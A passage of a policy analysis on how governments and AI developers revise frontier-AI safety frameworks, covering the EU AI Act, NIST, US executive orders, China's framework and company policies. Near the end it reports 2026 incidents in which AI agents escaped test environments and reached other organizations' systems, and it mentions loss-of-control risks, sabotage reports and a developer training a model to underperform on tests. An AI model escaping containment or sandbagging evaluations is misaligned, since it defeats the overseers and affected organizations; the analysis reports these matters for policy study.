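| Enforcement powers over new general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |

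The package thus loosened the rules on high-risk systems for 12 or 16 months and tightened others. It introduced new bans and, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

The postponement did not cover the general-purpose models that the Code concerns. Their developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes its powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. These powers apply whether or not a company has signed the Code, but for models that were already on the market in August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027.

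### Can a postponement count as learning?

The EU's main reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have what they needed to comply. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that lawmakers wanted the necessary standards and support measures in place first. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a similar account and explains that standards are meant to turn the law's general requirements into concrete procedures.

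Lawmakers wrongly predicted when the standards would be ready. Correcting that forecast is a modest form of learning, close to single-loop learning, because the aim of the rules stayed the same.

The postponed duties had never applied, so nobody could have observed whether they prevented harm or cost too much. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* cites "experience gathered from the implementation" of parts of the Act. Experience with the parts in force can show that preparation takes longer than expected, but not how the postponed parts would have worked.

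The stated reason, missing standards, would also have supported tying the new start to the publication of the standards, with a final date as a backstop. Fixed dates make it easier for companies to plan, but the rules may start before the standards are ready or long after. Standards bodies also lose some of the pressure to finish.

The delay also limits learning, because regulators can't study the effects of a rule that nobody has to follow. The postponement may still have been right, since enforcing vague duties without standards might mostly have produced confusion and lawsuits. But it should count as learning about implementation, and the EU can't claim to have learned how well its high-risk rules work until at least 2028.

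### Reviews of the Act and the Code

As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to amend the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The AI Office is supposed to encourage and facilitate updates to codes of practice as technology and standards develop, which leaves it a good deal of discretion.

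The final safety and security chapter specifies when companies should review their frameworks, but it has no clause or schedule for reviewing the Code itself. The drafters had promised a review clause in the second draft, and the third included an appendix recommending regular updates, with faster ones for emergencies. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed this because repeated revision might make the Code stronger.

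The drafters instead asked the Commission to create one. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces their statement, which recommends reviews at regular intervals, such as every two years, with input from independent experts. Emergency updates could take effect immediately but would be very rare. The regular reviews resemble the planned adaptation in American air quality law. They would protect companies from constant changes and give outsiders a date by which to collect evidence.

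They also identified a rule that would soon need attention. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Only a handful of models exceeded that threshold when the Act passed, but the drafters cited estimates that hundreds would within a few years. The Commission can raise the threshold or use other criteria, such as a model's capabilities. The drafters had a stake in this because they had written the chapter for a small number of companies. But the forecast is easy to check, so the threshold would be a good early test of whether the EU can update a rule in response to new evidence.

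As of early December 2026, no scheduled review appears to have changed either the Act or the Code. The July amendments to the Act came from a separate simplification package, and the Code's July 2025 text still appears to be current. It is too early to call this a failure, since even on a two-year cycle the Code's first review would not come until mid-2027.

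## How have government standards in the United States and China changed?

China published a framework for AI risks in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The United States has had a similar document since January 2023, but its text has not changed. Most American changes came when a president revoked an order or signed a new one, so readers usually have to compare two separate documents to see what changed. They can't do this for the newest American framework because it has no public text.

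### NIST's framework

The main American document is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The framework is voluntary and covers every kind of AI, so both a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications and a developer of advanced models can use it. It sets no capability thresholds, but it advises organizations to stop developing or deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks.

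NIST planned from the start to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, which it called a living document. It promised to log each change in a table with a date and description, and expected to hold a formal review with outside input by 2028. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, more than 240 organizations contributed to the first version over 18 months, and the agency published their feedback on its website. This is a better arrangement for learning than most companies have.

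The agency then added to its advice without changing the framework itself, so anyone who checked only the framework would have missed the addition. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) page, the agency published a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024, partly to fulfill an executive order of October 2023. The profile covers 12 risks, including confabulation, where a model confidently states something false, and information that could help someone build a weapon.

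In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The clearest target is the framework's Govern 3 category, which calls for prioritizing workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Another item calls for assessing the environmental impact of training models. Three of the 12 risks in the generative AI profile (harmful bias, environmental impacts and information integrity) are related to those topics, but the instruction covers only the main framework.

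The White House justified the instruction as a defense of free speech and American values. People can reasonably disagree about whether a standards agency should advise companies on misinformation, and an elected government may decide the question. The instruction still counts as drift under the definitions used here, because the administration decided what to delete before any formal review and cited no evidence that the passages had made AI riskier or the framework less useful.

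NIST has been slow to carry out the instruction. An unsigned summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, found no new version as of May 2026. In August 2026, thirteen months after the instruction, NIST's page still described a revision as "in progress", and none appears to have been published since. Organizations that follow version 1.0 are therefore still using passages that the administration wants removed.

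### Two drafts on misuse

NIST's guidance on the misuse of advanced models is closer in subject to the company frameworks. It came from the US AI Safety Institute, a small body set up within NIST in late 2023 to test advanced models and write guidelines for them. The first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also known as AI 800-1, lists seven objectives for developers, such as anticipating misuse, preventing model theft and measuring the danger before release.

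The institute released a second draft on January 15, 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the main changes:

- *Added risk.* The new draft puts more weight on the risk a model adds to what existing tools already make possible. This probably loosens the advice, because a developer can discount dangers that other products also pose.
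- *Open models.* It includes more advice for developers who publish their models' weights.
- *Other companies.* It extends the advice to companies that host models or build products on them, which tightens it.
- *Specific dangers.* Two new appendices apply the guidelines to chemical and biological weapons and to cyberattacks.

Groups with different aims welcomed the revisions. The AI Alliance, an industry coalition that promotes open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for stricter rules, also welcomed changes that matched its earlier feedback, such as more detail on when in a model's life cycle developers should act. As with the EU's code, these matches don't prove that the feedback led to the changes, but outsiders could compare requests with results because the institute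 had published both drafts and its own account of the changes.

The second draft soon lost its legal basis. The official notice, reproduced by FR Tracker, describes the draft as a response to the October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked five days after the draft came out. NIST still accepted comments until March 15. An update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) describes the project as active as of August 2025, but no final version appears to have followed. The institute thus improved its guidelines in response to criticism but never got to learn from their use.

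### Orders revoked and replaced

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), President Biden's executive order of October 30, required developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

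Three days later, Trump signed an order on American leadership in AI. The text, reproduced in CounselStack's notes to the US Code, describes the old policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". The order also directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and identify any actions that conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Officials were therefore reviewing the old actions after the revocation, and judging them against a new goal. They did not have to ask what developers' reports had cost or revealed. In Peter Hall's terms, this was a third-order change, because the government had changed its aims as well as its methods.

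The federal government then had no comparable order on advanced models for more than sixteen months. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed one, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It overlaps enough with the 2023 order to compare the two, although it is not presented as a successor.

| | Order of October 2023 | Order of June 2026 |
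|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Report training plans, security and test results | None, though they may offer the government early access |
| Models covered | At first, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations | Those above a threshold for hacking ability, set through a classified process |
| Who decides whether a model is covered | Developers could apply the published figure themselves | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
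| Main dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that evade human control | Cyberattacks |
| Testing guidance | Public guidelines from NIST | A classified benchmark |

The 2026 order loosens developers' obligations by letting them legally decline to share anything. It also forbids officials from treating its section on advanced models as permission to require a license. But its hacking threshold may be a better trigger than the 2023 computing-power threshold, because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A direct test of dangerous ability could catch a small, efficient model that the 2023 threshold would have missed. Outsiders can't judge whether it does, because the test is secret.

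### How 90 days became 30

Officials had almost finished a nearly identical order in late May. They had invited the heads of AI companies to the signing, then canceled the event. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the cancellation followed an overnight pressure campaign by figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. Trump publicly explained that he did not want a "blocker" to slow the American lead over China.

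The May draft would have let developers give the government access for up to 90 days before sharing a model with other "trusted partners", organizations that get a model early to strengthen their defenses. The signed order allows up to 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that some industry officials had wanted 14. The only other notable difference it identifies is that the signed order adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted.

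Neither text required developers to give any access, so the cut mostly limited what officials could ask for. That limit can still matter if companies find it hard to refuse a request from the White House. Thirty days also gives testers less time to find a dangerous ability, especially one that takes effort to draw out.

The signed order gives no reason for the shorter period. Its only stated motive for acting on advanced models is that AI has introduced "new national security considerations". Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, a law firm's note, attributes the change of course to the emergence of new frontier models. This is some evidence of learning, because an administration that had opposed oversight created a form of it after seeing more capable systems. Governments usually need a good reason to act against their stated preferences.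 But the official text doesn't record what officials had seen or who persuaded them to shorten the period. The public knows that the period was once longer only because of reporters and a leaked draft.

### Three names for one institute

The AI Safety Institute changed along with the orders. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It continued to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its new duties included serving as the industry's main government contact, assessing foreign AI systems and resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

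By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The newest name presumably follows from the White House's September 29 order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

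An agency's name may not show whether its work has changed, so it helps to look at what the staff do. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, though the center is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), another copy of the story, adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The informal reporting line doesn't appear in any charter or order. The end of publication matters more for learning, because the center's tests were a rare source of evidence that did not come from the developers.

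### A framework without a public text

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework for early access, and they finished it by about August 1. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House would show it only to participating companies. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them.

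Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its page *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release models, with no basis in legislation. The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says they revealed the framework only "very partly".

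Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what the government's index lists:

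| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

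The government cited the draft order as its record of the framework's legal authority. The draft dates from nine days before the final order, around the time of the canceled signing, so it might show how 90 days became 30.

Secrecy is partly justified here. A developer that knew the exact hacking tests could train a model to do badly on them, and the lists of trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer records. These reasons apply less to the framework itself if it mostly covers procedure. Officials could publish the steps, deadlines and rules for choosing partners, and keep the tests in a classified annex.

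Without a public text, a company outside the process would have no way to know if officials had rewritten the seven pages in September, let alone whether the new text was stricter. The index is a crude substitute. It gives a title, a length and a date, so a later index with a different date would at least reveal a new version.

Outsiders also can't compare the framework's text with what officials do. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* considers the framework voluntary "in name only". In June, before the framework existed, Axios' *AI+ Government* described a pattern of federal interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Suppose officials ask a developer to delay a model and it agrees. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the framework authorizes the request, whether officials stretched or ignored their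 rules to make it, or whether a rival got the same treatment.

To learn from an accident, investigators normally ask whether people broke a rule, which calls for better enforcement, or whether the rule was inadequate, which calls for a better one. Officials and participating companies may be able to answer that question among themselves, but they have the most reason to avoid an embarrassing answer.

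### China's two versions

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a voluntary guide, is the closer match to a company's version history. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, released version 1.0 on September 9, 2024, with its own English translation, which appears in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, unveiled version 2.0 on September 15, 2025. That version is also available in a bilingual text, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

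The word *anquan* in the Chinese title means both safety and security. The committee translated it as "safety", while CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* translates it as "security". An English reader could mistake this for a change of focus, but the Chinese title is the same.

| | 1.0, September 2024 | 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Risks inherent in the technology, and risks from its use | The same two, plus wider social and ethical effects of its use |
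| Loss of control | One of several ethical risks, placed in the future | Still a listed risk, and its prevention is now a guiding principle |
| Open-weight models | Flaws in a base model can spread to products built on it | Adds that criminals can turn open models into malicious ones |
| Weapons | AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Similar danger, with more on how models retrieve specialist knowledge |
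| Grading of risk | Recommends grading systems but sets no levels | Five levels, based on where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it is used |

The table shows fewer entirely new risks than some summaries suggest. Version 1.0 already covered misuse for weapons, which Longterm Wiki includes among the categories that version 2.0 added. Version 1.0 also described AI systems that might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from people. Version 2.0 mainly expanded what the drafters asked people to do about such dangers. It calls for people to keep the final say over AI systems and for emergency controls that can shut them off, and it gives more detailed technical advice for each stage of a system's life. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compared the first version to a declaration of goals and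 principles.

The new levels are a useful start, but they are hard to apply. Developers have to judge for themselves how capable a system is, without a specific test like the one Meta now publishes for hacking. Grading by setting and scale also works better for an AI system in a hospital than for a general model that millions of people use for many purposes. Because the framework is advisory, a developer whose system reaches the highest level can proceed without breaking any rule.

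Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read version 2.0 as evidence of growing concern about the abuse of open models and loss of control. They also noted the Communist Party's continued focus on controlling information. Within two months of each other, the US and Chinese governments took contrasting positions on content, neither based on a measurement of risk. The US government told its standards agency to stop mentioning misinformation, while the Chinese government reaffirmed content control as a central purpose of AI safety.

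China gave technical reasons for the new version. China Daily mentions powerful reasoning models and capable small models with open weights, which had made AI much easier to deploy. Geopolitechs adds agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and progress toward brain-computer interfaces. These developments were real and came before the revision, and the additions on open models follow from them fairly directly, which is better evidence of learning than a general appeal to experience.

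The official account cites no incidents, test results or experience of companies that had used version 1.0. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the shift toward human control a "major leap", but the commentary appeared on the regulator's own website. The account also omits interests that might have shaped the text. Version 1.0 was meant to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic project, so the committee was partly writing for foreign governments. Longterm Wiki names Alibaba and Huawei among the organizations that helped develop version 2.0. Alibaba publishes open models, so it had a stake in any advice about them. This doesn't show that Alibaba softened the advice, but nobody can check without published drafts or comments.

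Both versions came out during China's cybersecurity week in September. A third version on the same schedule would have appeared in September 2026, but it is unclear whether one did.

### Which pattern leaves better evidence?

A revised document is easier to learn from than a replacement because each provision has an obvious counterpart in the earlier version, so readers can ask, for example, why China expanded its section on open models. When a document is replaced, readers first have to decide which provisions correspond, and the new author doesn't have to explain why parts of the old text have no successor. The 2026 order, for instance, doesn't explain why developers no longer have to report on biological weapons, because it is a new text that never contained that duty.

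Replacing a framework may expose its mistakes better than revising it, because a new government has reason to publicize its predecessor's failures, while officials who revise their own framework have an interest in presenting each change as progress. The Trump administration could have published what the 2023 reporting rules cost companies and how little, if anything, officials had done with the reports. That evidence would have been valuable even if the motive for publishing it was political. Instead, the administration revoked the order first and looked for conflicts with its own policy afterward.

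Revising the same document over time doesn't guarantee learning either. If NIST makes the deletions the White House asked for, they will appear as an ordinary revision, perhaps with an entry in the table of changes. The entry may record who ordered the deletions, but it can't include evidence about risk to support them, because nobody gathered any.

The best evidence in either country comes from NIST's two drafts on misuse, because NIST published the texts, took public comments and explained its changes. China's framework has gone further in one sense, because its second version followed a year of public use. An independent study of how Chinese developers applied version 1.0 would help show whether the second version corrected real faults. An equivalent US study would have to start with the seven pages dated July 31.

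## What prompts revisions?

Developers most often cite experience as the reason for revising a framework. Other possible causes are a model nearing a threshold, competitors' actions, a new law, an incident and outside criticism. Most revisions have several plausible causes, and the developer chooses which to mention.

### Experience and approaching thresholds

Anthropic's version 2.0 is the strongest example of a revision prompted by experience. The company listed four specific shortfalls from its first year and linked three of them to changes in the policy, so the evidence clearly came before the revision. OpenAI also cited experience in April 2025, writing that a year of work on safety frameworks had given it "greater clarity" about how to approach categories of risk, but it named no event that led to this.

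Another argument from experience is that Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. GovAI lists this among the justifications for version 3.0. Anthropic's later behavior is consistent with the argument. It declared its research threshold met nine months after removing the strictest duties attached to it, although its share offering gave it another reason to disclose. But if cost could influence when Anthropic declared a threshold met, it could also influence how the company rewrote one.

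The timing of version 3.0 also suggests that an approaching threshold prompted the revision. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Under the policy then in force, a model counted as having crossed the threshold if Anthropic could not rule it out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. Anthropic, however, justified the rewrite mainly with its collective-action argument.

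Two weeks is too short for a comprehensive rewrite, so Anthropic must already have been drafting it. The company also gained fairly little from removing this threshold. It already had ASL-3 protections, and on February 10 it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. That report was much like the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required. Anthropic gained more from dropping its commitment to the next standard, security against theft by states.

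OpenAI gave approaching thresholds as a reason for its 2025 revision. It wrote that its models would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm, so it needed safeguards it could rely on. By June 2025, according to OpenAI, its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, as it had forecast. A developer close to a threshold has a good reason to write better rules about safeguards, but also a reason to want rules it can easily meet. OpenAI's revision served both purposes by introducing Safeguards Reports and replacing a fixed limit on releases with a judgment about whether the safeguards were sufficient.

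### Critics and lawmakers

Anthropic credited outside readers for version 3.1, which it published 37 days after version 3.0. Readers had noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to AI capabilities as a whole or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic made the rule clearer by choosing capabilities as a whole, which is the harder test for a model to meet and therefore the more lenient reading for the company.

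Criticism seems to have less effect when acting on it would demand more of the developer. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions to the revision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update but objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models trained further). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might give risks less priority just as models came closer to posing them. Others objected to the removal of persuasion from the framework. OpenAI appears not to have changed the framework in response to any of these criticisms.

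Persuasion returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. This document is the strongest evidence that law prompts revisions. OpenAI cited legal requirements as its reason, the EU code lists manipulation among its risks, and the European Commission would gain the power to enforce the underlying duties about nine weeks later. It is unusual for the stated reason, content and timing all to support the same explanation. But OpenAI responded to the law by writing this second document and left its voluntary framework unchanged.

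Unlike companies, governments also revise rules because elections change who is in power. The change of president explains the timing of President Trump's revocation of the 2023 order better than any of the six causes does.

### Rivals and competitor clauses

Developers sometimes revise a framework to adopt a rival's good ideas. In footnotes to version 2 of its framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing risks. A rival's revision can also serve as an excuse, and GovAI worried that other companies would cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework to justify weakening their own commitments. Six weeks after that version, Meta replaced "Stop development" with "Develop with Mitigations" in its framework. Meta gave no reason, and its move toward closed models explains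 the change at least as well as Anthropic's revision does.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the strongest example of competitors prompting a revision, though Anthropic was responding to a forecast about them. Several developers, including Anthropic, also refer to competitors in the text of their policies. The table compares these clauses, using GovAI's account of Anthropic's older ones.

| Clause | Trigger | What the developer may or must do | If the evidence is unclear |
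|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent | May loosen its restrictions | Safeguards stay up |
| Anthropic, from version 2.0 until February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, while pressing the US government to regulate | Safeguards stay up |
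| OpenAI, since April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, on three conditions | Safeguards stay up |
| Google DeepMind, current | Other developers apply less security to similar models than Google DeepMind recommends | May accept the same level | The company decides |
| Anthropic since February 2026: in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | No duty to delay |
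| Anthropic since February 2026: careful competitors | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Must match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay until it can | No duty to match |
| Anthropic since February 2026: a better safeguard elsewhere | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Must make a significant effort to match it | No duty to match |

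The Meta provisions compared here contain no such clause, and the company's 2026 baseline for new harm makes it harder for Meta to use a rival's dangerous model as an excuse.

The last column matters most because evidence about rivals is usually unclear. OpenAI has to "rigorously confirm" that a rival has acted before it lowers its safeguards, so they stay in place when the evidence is uncertain. Anthropic now has to do more only when there is evidence, so it can proceed under the same uncertainty. GovAI describes this as a change in Anthropic's baseline, from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them to weaker ones that it adds to if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

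GovAI concludes from a footnote in Anthropic's older policy that the company's commitments were always conditional in principle. Anthropic could therefore have used the footnote if a reckless rival had appeared, without rewriting the policy. GovAI argues that relying on the footnote would have tempted the company to claim that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Version 3.0 doesn't remove that temptation, but it requires wider approval for a Risk Report that relies heavily on such a claim.

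OpenAI's three conditions are fairly strict. The company must judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit that it is lowering them, and keep them "more protective than the other AI developer". However, version 2 also lets the Safety Advisory Group consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't have to disclose that judgment publicly, so it could take a rival's conduct into account without invoking the clause. It doesn't appear to have relied on a rival's conduct when it released Astra, its first Critical model, since it justified the release by the model's own safeguards.

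### How the clauses could play out between two developers

OpenAI and Anthropic both present their clauses as protection against a race to the bottom. Goldman and Kahn report that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, saw OpenAI's revision as a sign that the race was speeding up. Either view could turn out to be right.

Suppose developers A and B both have a clause like OpenAI's, and we can rate their safeguards from 0 to 10. If A is at 8 and B is at 3, the clause allows A to drop to 4. A is still more careful than B, but B's low standard has halved the protection A provides. If both start at 6 and judge each other's safeguards accurately, neither can lower its own, because each has to stay above the other.

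But companies keep some of their safeguards secret. Suppose developers A and B each underestimate the other's safeguards by 2 points. A sees B at 4 and drops from 6 to 5. B then sees A at 3 and drops to 4. A sees B at 2 and drops to 3. The decline continues even though each believes it is the more protective one. OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation is valuable mainly because it could prevent this.

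Suppose both companies start at 4 and each promises to go to 8 once the other can show that it has. This resembles Anthropic's clause on careful competitors. If B reaches 8 for some other reason, A has to follow, and both end up safer. But if neither moves, both can stay at 4 indefinitely without breaking a promise, so the clause can maintain a high standard only after something else has established it.

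Anthropic's clause on better safeguards elsewhere could prompt improvements because it applies even if only one competitor has one better safeguard. If one company is better at monitoring and another is better at security, each can copy the other and both improve. The duty is weaker, though, because it never requires a delay.

In all of these cases, the developer that would bear the burden also judges whether the trigger has occurred. An outside body with access to both companies could correct one company's mistaken view of the other, and could tell each when the other was ready to act. Anthropic wrote in its policy that third-party governance of all the relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. Until such a body exists, it is safer to require strong proof before lowering safeguards and little proof before raising them. OpenAI's clause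 follows that principle better than Anthropic's current ones.

### Did the 2026 incidents change any framework?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and reached other organizations' systems. Both companies then changed their practices, but neither appears to have revised its framework by early December.

On August 18, OpenAI said the incident was one of two developments that led to its new safeguards, and that it "will evolve" the *Preparedness Framework*. Two weeks later, it judged Astra under the existing framework. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists nine posts from October 7 to November 9, including an updated Model Spec and an account of how the company detects misalignment, but no new framework.

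OpenAI may need little new text to cover the failure. It says its later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. The company had not applied all of them to the model it was testing. A short clause extending the framework's safeguards to models being tested would address much of the problem, so drafting difficulties alone are unlikely to explain why OpenAI has not added one after more than three months. It may be saving the change for a larger revision, since it also wants the new framework to reflect future models and to involve outside organizations.

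Anthropic reported three incidents on July 30, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another involving a Claude model on August 4. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to an operational security failure and two problems with the models' behavior. The company promised an in-depth analysis and planned an independent review with METR. On December 2, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect three weeks before the first disclosure, as current.

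The companies' conduct therefore provides a good deal of evidence that they learned from the incidents, but the frameworks provide almost none. The policy does require Anthropic to describe noteworthy changes in its safeguards in its next Risk Report, due by about February 2027. The report will put some of the new practice on record, though this is weaker than a rule requiring it.

### The main revisions side by side

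The table covers the larger company revisions, a few small ones that changed an important rule, and two government examples. It lists an upgraded model, a safety report or an assessment date instead of a new release where that is more relevant.

| Revision | Direction | Stated reason | Nearest release or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, Oct 15, 2024 | Looser on testing, tighter on procedure | A year's experience | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7 days later |
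| Google DeepMind 2.0, Feb 4, 2025 | Mixed | For removing the autonomy threshold, a new section covered most of the danger | Summit deadline for the Seoul commitments, 6 days later |
| OpenAI 2, Apr 15, 2025 | Looser on testing, tighter on misalignment | Stronger models, faster releases, experience | GPT-4.1, the same week |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 14, 2025 | Looser | The relevant threats depend little on insiders | Claude Opus 4, 8 days later |
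| China 2.0, Sep 15, 2025 | Mostly more detailed advice | New kinds of models | None close |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, Sep 22, 2025 | Mixed | Sharper focus on critical threats | EU duties for general-purpose models, 7 weeks earlier |
| Anthropic 3.0, Feb 24, 2026 | Looser on pausing, tighter on reporting | Collective action | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, 14 days earlier |
| Meta 2, Apr 7, 2026 | Mixed | None for individual changes | Muse Spark safety report, 21 days later |
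| OpenAI *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 28, 2026 | New document | Legal requirements | EU enforcement powers, 9 weeks later |
| Anthropic 3.4, Jul 8, 2026 | Looser on the research threshold | A problem that came up in discussion | Date of the August risk assessment, 7 days later |
| EU AI Act amendments, Jul 27, 2026 | Mostly looser | Standards not ready | Original start of many duties, 6 days later |

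Eight of the eleven revisions fall within three weeks of a release, a report or a deadline, but such events are common. If a developer has one every eight weeks, then 42 of every 56 days, or three-quarters, are within three weeks of one, so chance alone would produce about eight out of eleven. OpenAI's revision shows how little this timing can mean, because it fell near the release of GPT-4.1, which the company said was not a frontier model and released without a safety report.

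Some rules were changed when they were about to apply. Anthropic did this with its rule on insiders in version 2.2, its threshold for entry-level research in version 3.0, and its doubling test in version 3.4, and the EU did it by postponing duties. All four changes loosened the rule. OpenAI may also have changed its limit on releases when it was about to apply, though neither version of that limit is clearly stricter.

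Four cases can't establish a cause, partly because the table includes only revised documents and leaves out the occasions when a model approached a threshold and the developer kept the rule. For example, Anthropic kept its ASL-3 threshold for weapons when it released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI kept its rule on halting development when Astra reached Critical. Suppose developers loosened a rule on four of ten occasions when it was about to apply and on four of ten when it was not. An approaching threshold would then make no difference, but a list of revisions could still contain four examples of rules loosened when they were about to apply.

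The eleven cases also aren't independent, because four come from Anthropic and the companies borrow from one another. The developers wrote the stated reasons themselves, and a company that revises often and explains its revisions gives critics more material than one that does neither.

### Learning under uncertainty, or relief from rules about to bind?

The more favorable explanation is that revisions cluster near thresholds because people discover a rule's flaws there. A vague threshold causes no trouble while models are far below it. Once staff have to apply it, they find that reasonable people disagree about what it means, as researchers at Anthropic and METR did with the research threshold. A developer acting entirely in good faith would then revise the rule just when doing so looks worst. Many of its revisions might also loosen the rules, if its first draft was too cautious.

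The less favorable explanation is that companies also see at that moment what they would give up by following a rule. It is easy to make a promise about future models, but keeping it may mean delaying a product that is almost ready. This would explain why the clearest loosenings affect testing, security and pauses, while many additions are reports and procedures. It would also explain why the companies were slow to add rules after the incidents. Anthropic published four revisions in the 14 weeks from April 2 to July 8, then none in the 21 weeks to December 2, although it changed its practice considerably in that time.

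It is still sensible to wait for an investigation before writing a permanent rule, because a hasty rule might soon need another revision. Even without new text in their frameworks, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run and Anthropic put off pretraining its next models. A developer that wanted only relief from its commitments would not have accepted these setbacks.

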